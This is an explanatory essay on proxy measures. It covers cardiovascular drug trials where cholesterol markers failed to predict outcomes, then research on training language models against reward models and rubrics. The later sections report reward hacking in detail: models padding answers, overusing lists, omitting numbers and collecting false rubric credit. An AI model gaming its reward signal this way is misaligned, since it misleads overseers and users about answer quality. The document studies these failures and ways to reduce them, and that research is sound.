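Eli Lilly's evacetrapib seemed to avoid torcetrapib's side effects and changed cholesterol even more. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports the outcome trial, ACCELERATE, which assigned 6,038 patients to evacetrapib and 6,054 to placebo. All had high-risk vascular disease, and nearly all were already taking a statin. The average changes were as follows, with medians for the three markers with an asterisk.

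| Marker | Evacetrapib | Placebo | Better or worse with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | +133.2% | +1.6% | Better |
| LDL cholesterol | −31.1% | +6.0% | Better |
| Apolipoprotein A1 (the main protein in HDL) | +50.5% | +1.1% | Better |
| Apolipoprotein B (a protein in LDL) | −15.5% | +3.8% | Better |
| Lipoprotein(a)* | −22.3% | 0% | Better |
| Triglycerides* | −6.0% | 0% | Better |
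| C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation)* | +8.6% | 0% | Worse |
| Systolic blood pressure | +1.2 mm Hg | 0 mm Hg | Worse |

Evacetrapib improved all six blood-fat markers but had no effect on the main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke, procedures to reopen arteries and hospital admission for unstable angina. At least one of these happened to 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% of those on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.11). An independent board had recommended stopping the trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a benefit.

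The result casts particular doubt on LDL cholesterol as a proxy. Lincoff and colleagues say that a fall of this size would normally reduce major coronary events by about 15%, but their confidence interval makes a reduction of more than 9% in the main outcome unlikely. However, the main outcome is not identical to major coronary events. For heart attacks alone, the interval was wider, from 0.84 to 1.18, and just included a 15% reduction.

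Lincoff and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that HDL might protect only people whose arteries are still healthy, since most studies linking it to lower risk followed people who were healthy at the start. Another is that blocking CETP might produce HDL that doesn't work properly. In an earlier trial, however, evacetrapib improved the blood's ability to draw cholesterol out of cells, which counts against the second explanation. But this ability is also a proxy, and nobody had shown that improving it helps patients.

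Their explanation for LDL seems more promising. Statins make the body clear LDL particles from the blood, whereas a CETP inhibitor could leave many of the particles there with less cholesterol in each. Every LDL particle carries one molecule of apolipoprotein B, so apolipoprotein B is a better guide to the number of particles than LDL cholesterol is. It fell by only about half as much as LDL cholesterol. If the benefit depends on the number of particles, and statins lower both measures by the same percentage, the expected reduction in events shrinks from 15% to about 8%. The trial's results don't rule out a reduction of 8%. If statins lower apolipoprotein B by less than LDL cholesterol, the expected reduction is larger than 8% and the explanation fits less well.

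The investigators also considered a hidden toxic effect. The rise in blood pressure was too small to matter much by itself, but it could be a sign of something worse. They doubted that 26 months of treatment was too short, since in earlier statin trials the groups' results had begun to differ within three to six months.

Fewer patients died on evacetrapib than on placebo, 3.8% compared with 4.6% (P = 0.04). Lincoff and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the drug showed no significant effect on the main outcome. They also did not adjust the P value for the number of outcomes they tested. It would be unwise to call the drug a success by changing its goal after seeing the results.

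### Anacetrapib and obicetrapib

Before starting a large outcome trial of anacetrapib, researchers checked whether it shared torcetrapib's harm. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients* (2010) reports large improvements in both HDL and LDL cholesterol, and a 94% probability that the drug would not cause the 25% increase in cardiovascular events seen with torcetrapib. Checking for a known harm was sensible, but the calculation addressed only harm of that size.

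Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues (2017) then ran the outcome trial, REVEAL. They randomly assigned 30,449 adults with vascular disease, all on intensive atorvastatin treatment, to anacetrapib or placebo. This time the drug modestly reduced major coronary events.

Three drugs raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol, but one caused harm, one made no difference and one helped a little. A fourth, dalcetrapib, raised HDL cholesterol by 30%, left LDL cholesterol unchanged and did not reduce cardiovascular events. A rule requiring both markers to improve would have rejected dalcetrapib and accepted the other three, only one of which reduced cardiovascular events.

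Many researchers now think that any benefit from these drugs came from lowering LDL. On this view, HDL does not cause or prevent heart disease, so dalcetrapib, which barely changed LDL, could not help, while anacetrapib helped modestly by removing some LDL particles. Evacetrapib should also have helped a little, but its trial may have missed the benefit by chance or because it was too small. Torcetrapib's side effect outweighed any benefit from lowering LDL.

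This account is plausible, but researchers assembled it after seeing the results, with a separate adjustment for nearly every drug. A fifth drug, obicetrapib, will provide a fairer test because its outcome trial, PREVAIL, is still running. Obicetrapib lowers LDL cholesterol by up to 40%. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the company developing it, reported in November that over 9,500 patients had enrolled and that it expected an interim result in the first quarter of 2027.

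The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026 based on its effect on LDL cholesterol, before the results of the outcome trial, PREVAIL, were known. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports encouraging early evidence from a smaller trial, BROADWAY, which found 21% fewer major cardiovascular events over one year. NewAmsterdam originally designed PREVAIL to detect a 20% reduction and later expanded it to detect 15%. If obicetrapib helps only as modestly as anacetrapib did, PREVAIL could still miss the benefit.

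The company has also changed the main outcome to include all procedures to reopen arteries instead of only urgent ones. This increases the number of events and makes an effect easier to detect. But some planned procedures depend on a doctor's judgement, so the new outcome is a little further from what patients care about most.

Obicetrapib changes HDL and LDL together, so even a clear success wouldn't show which marker mattered. A head teacher who raises homework and class time together has the same problem.

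### What genes add

Researchers can use genetic data to separate the effects of the two markers, a method called Mendelian randomisation. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing carriers of a variant with non-carriers resembles a randomised trial that starts at conception. If HDL cholesterol protects the heart, people with a variant that raises HDL without affecting other markers should have fewer heart attacks. They generally do not, which is the main genetic reason for doubting that HDL itself prevents heart attacks.

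Variants that weaken CETP are less useful for this purpose. Lincoff and colleagues note that these variants raise HDL cholesterol and that some studies, but not all, link them to lower cardiovascular risk. Because CETP moves cholesterol between HDL and LDL, any protection could come from lower LDL.

Ordinary correlations with HDL cholesterol can also mislead in the other direction. Some studies have linked very high HDL cholesterol to more deaths. NewAmsterdam Pharma says its own analysis, which included genetic evidence, traced this link to alcohol. Drinking is a confounder because it both raises HDL cholesterol and harms health. The company has an interest in this conclusion because its drug raises HDL cholesterol.

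A trial reported in November 2026 showed that genetic support does not guarantee that a drug will work. It tested pelacarsen, the first treatment aimed specifically at lowering lipoprotein(a) to complete an outcome trial. Lipoprotein(a) is a particle similar to LDL whose level depends largely on a person's genes. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, notes that human genetics had long supported it as a cause of cardiovascular disease.

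HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) describes a trial in which 4,157 patients received monthly injections of pelacarsen and 4,165 received placebo. After a year, the typical lipoprotein(a) level was 64.4 nmol/L with pelacarsen and 233.4 nmol/L with placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group had major cardiovascular events.

One reason for caution is that many patients stopped treatment early. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% did so on pelacarsen and 18.3% on placebo. But among patients who took their treatment without interruption, 11% of the pelacarsen group had an event, compared with 10.1% of the placebo group. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because patients who persist with a drug may differ from those who stop, but it gives no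 sign that early stopping hid a benefit.

The genetic evidence could be correct even if the drug does not help these patients. Genetic variants lower lipoprotein(a) for life, whereas pelacarsen lowered it for a few years in people who already had heart disease. Perhaps the particle does most of its damage early. It would then be a cause of heart disease, but lowering it by the time doctors prescribed the drug would help little.

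The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the researchers still recommend measuring everyone's lipoprotein(a). This is consistent with the trial's results, because a marker can help predict heart attacks even if lowering it doesn't prevent them.

### Where the gains carried over

Statins are the clearest success. They lower both LDL cholesterol and C-reactive protein, whereas evacetrapib slightly increased C-reactive protein. Lincoff and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 26 randomised trials with 170,000 participants as evidence that lowering LDL cholesterol with statins substantially reduces deaths and complications from cardiovascular disease. The trials covered more than one statin and more than one group of patients.

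Ezetimibe strengthens the case that lowering LDL helps, because it isn't a statin. It lowered LDL cholesterol by 24% in its outcome trial, and the two groups' results began to differ within a year. Like statins, ezetimibe makes the body clear more LDL from the blood. A side effect peculiar to statins could explain their benefit but not ezetimibe's.

LDL cholesterol was therefore a good guide for statins and ezetimibe but a poor one for evacetrapib, although all three lowered it. The marker's reliability depends partly on how the drug changes it, so a doctor who knows only that LDL cholesterol fell by 31% lacks the most useful piece of information.

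A filter that rejects any drug that worsens HDL, LDL, blood pressure or C-reactive protein would exclude torcetrapib and evacetrapib. But we would be choosing those markers after learning which drugs failed. The filter might also reject useful drugs for harmless changes, since almost any drug makes something slightly worse.

### Why these failures give no error rate

Torcetrapib and evacetrapib improved several markers and still failed, but we can't tell from these two cases how often this happens. To work that out, we would need to know how many drugs improved all their markers. If three of them later failed, the failure rate is 30% if there were ten such drugs in total and 1% if there were 300. Surprising failures attract commentaries and news reports, whereas drugs that do what their markers suggested are quickly forgotten.

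The filter may also reject drugs that would have helped. This error is harder to see because companies have little reason to run a years-long outcome trial of a drug whose markers look bad. Unusually, researchers ran an outcome trial of dalcetrapib even though it had no effect on LDL cholesterol. Some drugs that pass the filter never get an outcome trial either, if regulators approve them on markers alone and nobody runs one afterwards.

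A better estimate would start with every trial of a defined group of treatments that measured both the marker and the outcome, including trials in which both improved. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend a method of this kind, which treats the effects on the marker and the outcome in each trial as one draw from a joint distribution. Researchers can estimate this distribution from past trials, then calculate the probability that the next treatment will improve the marker but harm the patient.

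This probability depends on the average size of the effects as well as their correlation. Suppose the effects on the marker and the outcome each vary across trials with a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.9 and each averages 0.5, about 6% of new treatments would improve the marker and worsen the outcome. If their correlation is only 0.2 but each averages 2, the figure is about 2%. A marker that tracks the outcome closely across trials can therefore still be dangerous to rely on when the typical treatment has little effect.

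Shafie Khorassani and colleagues add patient characteristics such as age, because the risk may be low for one group and high for another. A drug that looked safe in past trials could therefore be more dangerous in a new trial with different patients.

Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, use several markers together to predict a treatment's effect on an outcome. They apply their method to trials in relapsing remitting multiple sclerosis, using the relapse rate and the number of active lesions on brain scans to predict worsening disability. To test the predictions, they hide one trial's effect on disability, predict it from that trial's markers and the results of the other trials, and check whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. They repeat this for each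 trial.

A second marker helps less the more it duplicates the first. If the effect on each marker correlates at 0.7 with the effect on the outcome, one marker leaves 51% of the variation in the outcome effect unexplained. Adding a second reduces this to 25% if the effects on the two markers correlate at 0.3, but only to 48% if they correlate at 0.9. For CETP inhibitors, HDL and LDL cholesterol may be close to the 0.9 case, because blocking one protein changes both.

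Like Hsiao and Parast's method, these methods assume that the new drug resembles the old ones. A model built from statin trials would have predicted a clear benefit for evacetrapib, and testing the model by leaving out one statin trial at a time would not have revealed the problem. The first CETP inhibitor to reach an outcome trial was the one that increased deaths, and there were no earlier outcome trials of that class from which to build a model.

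## Training language models on several reward signals

Developers of language models can train the same model many times on different combinations of proxies and check each version against a better measure of quality, whereas drug researchers rarely get more than one outcome trial for each drug. The usual proxy is a reward model, a neural network that scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on people's choices between two answers, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people choose.

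Developers can then use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the model itself to write higher-scoring answers. They usually subtract a penalty from the score based on how far the model has moved from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A lower KL penalty allows stronger optimisation.

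### Ensembles judged by a larger model

Human raters are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces them with a large "gold" reward model, which labels the training data for a smaller reward model. Optimising against the smaller model raises the gold score at first and then lowers it, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. On a causal graph, the features of an answer cause both scores. Adding a feature that raises both improves the answer as the gold model measures it, while adding one that raises only the smaller model's score is a direct manipulation of that score.

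*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ensemble of five small reward models is safer than one. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

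Some invented scores show how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 from all | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 3 from all | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first, but the other two rules do not. All three rank the third answer above both.

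With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score never fell with the two cautious rules, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

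Coste and colleagues also found that, during training with noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew by about two and a half times when they optimised the mean, but by only about 20% when they penalised disagreement. This supports their explanation that a language model trained on the mean exploits individual members that overrate its answers.

However, the same gold model provided the labels and judged the results, so a mistake in the labels could not show up as a fall in the gold score, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, human labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and every reward model trained on their choices could learn the same mistake. It is also hard to tell from the curves which form of Goodhart's law applies. In the comments on the blog post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers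 thought that part of the regressional form could be cleanly separated but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether shared training leads to shared errors. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models learned from human preferences for two of the three tasks, summarising posts and answering as an assistant.

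The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When one of these models was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. Scores from other reward models rose by 89% as much if they came from the same pretraining run, and by 76% as much if they came from a different one. Because the researchers set the seeds themselves, this is experimental evidence that shared pretraining makes reward models share errors.

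An ensemble of models from different pretraining runs should therefore be harder to exploit, and in the experiments it was. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, as scored by a much larger reward model. Both ensembles have five members and use the mean of their members' rewards.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
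|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The more diverse ensemble reached a higher peak and declined less afterwards, but it still declined under the strongest optimisation. With larger reward models, both kinds of ensemble kept improving over this range. The larger model that gave these scores was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so its scores may have been too high. Evaluation by a separate language model not trained on that data showed more cases of decline.

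Some failures persisted in every ensemble. On the assistant task, training raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with each of three of its members used alone. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

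The list format is plausibly a shared manipulation, with an arrow in the causal graph from the format to every member's score and none to quality. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that training on different members pushed the language model in the same direction, which fits this reading. They did not vary an answer's format while keeping its content fixed, so the graph remains an interpretation.

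They also disagree with Coste and colleagues about how to combine the scores. In the largest summarisation test, summaries chosen by a diverse ensemble's mean score beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the ensemble's lowest score and 85% for a single reward model. Using the lowest score may have helped more in Coste and colleagues' experiment because noisy labels led individual reward models to make different errors, whereas models trained on human data may have shared more of their errors.

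Later researchers have reduced the computation ensembles need by letting the members share more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on top of one network and reports less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. However, this sharing may lead the members to make more of the same errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles whose members have their own small adapters inside the network resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differ only in the final layer.

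### Rewards for different qualities

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined two rewards for different qualities, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model even then, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results by an average of other text measures not used in training, which is a weaker standard than human ratings.

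When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results for both rewards and found that the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards. That is plausible, but they did not vary the correlation to see whether the peaks moved.

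Their most successful method keeps the language model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its proxy point. It beat ordinary training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and its results held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting both targets 10% higher or lower made the result worse. A version that let the rewards exceed their targets also did slightly worse, as the intent score drifted past its proxy point.

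In this experiment, raising both rewards improved the conversation up to a point, then made it worse. The result counts against joint maximisation, but it does not help a developer who cannot measure quality. Moskovitz and colleagues needed the evaluation score to find the targets, just as the school needed somebody to know that 8 hours of maths was enough. They suggest pausing training from time to time to ask human raters about quality. They tested only two rewards, in one setting.

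### Many criteria at once

More recent work often replaces the overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Training then resembles the head teacher's situation, but with dozens of proxies instead of two.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with about 26 grading criteria. Either a weak or a strong grader scored the model's answers, and the researchers compared that grader's decisions with those of three leading language models from different companies. They counted credit from the grader as false if all three models rejected it.

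With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score soon levelled off. The share of false credits among newly satisfied criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine with the weak grader.

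The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. Averaging several graders' decisions might therefore remove less of this error than hoped, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

They next asked whether accurate grading was enough. With the rubric, the panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

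The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

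Adding material raises scores on many criteria at once, but has the side effect of lowering quality in ways that few criteria cover. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they trained each version only once. They propose testing the mechanism properly by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise specific faults.

They also tracked the model's progress on the rubric without a panel, by comparing how likely the model was to write a given answer with and without the rubric in front of it. The gap between the two likelihoods correlated closely with the panel's rubric score (0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak grader it indicated roughly when to stop training. Under the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The gap can therefore be used to detect when the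 model has stopped improving on the rubric, but not whether the rubric leaves something out.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of how to combine proxies. It keeps the training criteria fixed and changes only the rule that turns them into a reward. It measures quality with separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model applies these criteria, so the standard is independent of the training rubric but is not a clinician's judgement.

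Under the usual weighted sum, a model can get the most important decision wrong and still earn most of the reward by meeting easier criteria. Suppose an answer is scored on one critical decision and two easy reminders, all with equal weight, and the model gets the decision right in 10% of its answers. The reminders alone can earn two-thirds of the maximum reward in every answer. If the reward requires all three criteria to hold, adding the reminders earns at most a tenth of the maximum on average, and the model gains far more by improving the decision. For yes-or-no criteria, this rule is the same as taking the minimum score.

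The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. It also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. These are the medical results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Version | Score on training-style rubrics | Score on physicians' criteria |
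|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Two language models that compared the answers without a rubric also chose the original model's answers over those of the model trained on the sum, in about 66% and 94% of cases.

The answers had become four times as long, but shortening them by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause of the loss. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only when it also stopped the model from learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The combining rule therefore matters, but it does not account for most of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out important faults, may account for much of the rest. Even ProRubric recovers less than 40% of the loss.

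Another test, closer to a causal experiment, measured how editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases changed the reward. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning added about 1 point under every rule.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
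| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Each edit intervenes on one feature of the answer, so the table shows what affects the reward, not just what correlates with it. When the reward is a sum, naming an item manipulates it directly and raises it far more than deleting the key recommendation lowers it. ProRubric greatly reduces this imbalance, but making both edits still leaves the reward unchanged.

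The damage did not occur in every domain. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the sum, and in dialogue they preferred it more often than not. In science, one judge preferred the original model in about 1% of cases and the other in about 90%. A disagreement this large means at least one judge, though used as a stronger standard, was itself a poor proxy.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but scores a random subset of its criteria at each step, so the training target varies. If the criteria have equal weights and an equal chance of selection, an answer's average score is the same as under the full rubric. The same answer therefore still scores best on average, so any protection must come from how training responds to the variation. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins.

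### Separating quality from its correlates

Some researchers use a causal graph to design the reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on qualities such as factuality and relevance. Their relation to the reward should stay the same if other people labelled the data, but the reward's correlations with length or formatting might change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation in a similar way and tries to stop features such as length from affecting the reward.

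A small calculation shows how that path can arise. Let a hidden variable U affect both the quality of an answer, C, and its length, L, and let the reward model see only a noisy measure of quality, Ĉ:

C = U + e1

L = U + e2

Ĉ = C + e3

If U and the errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of quality is

0.6 Ĉ + 0.2 L

The reward model gives length a positive weight although length has no effect on quality. On ordinary answers the weight is useful because it raises the share of variation in quality that the model explains from 67% to 70%. It becomes harmful when a language model pads its answers, because each extra unit of length then adds 0.2 to the reward without improving quality. Five reward models fitted to the same data would all learn roughly this weight, so an ensemble of them would give a padded answer similar scores.

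*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar graph and finds a weight on length of about 0.53. After a statistical adjustment for length, the weight is close to zero, so padding adds almost no reward. The simulation contains no language model and assumes that length has no effect of its own. Developers of a real system have to decide whether that assumption holds, because a question that needs a full explanation may well deserve a longer answer.

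They also have to know which features to adjust for. In Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists. Anyone searching the data for misleading correlates of quality would have had no reason to pick out the list format, yet the language model learned to overuse it.
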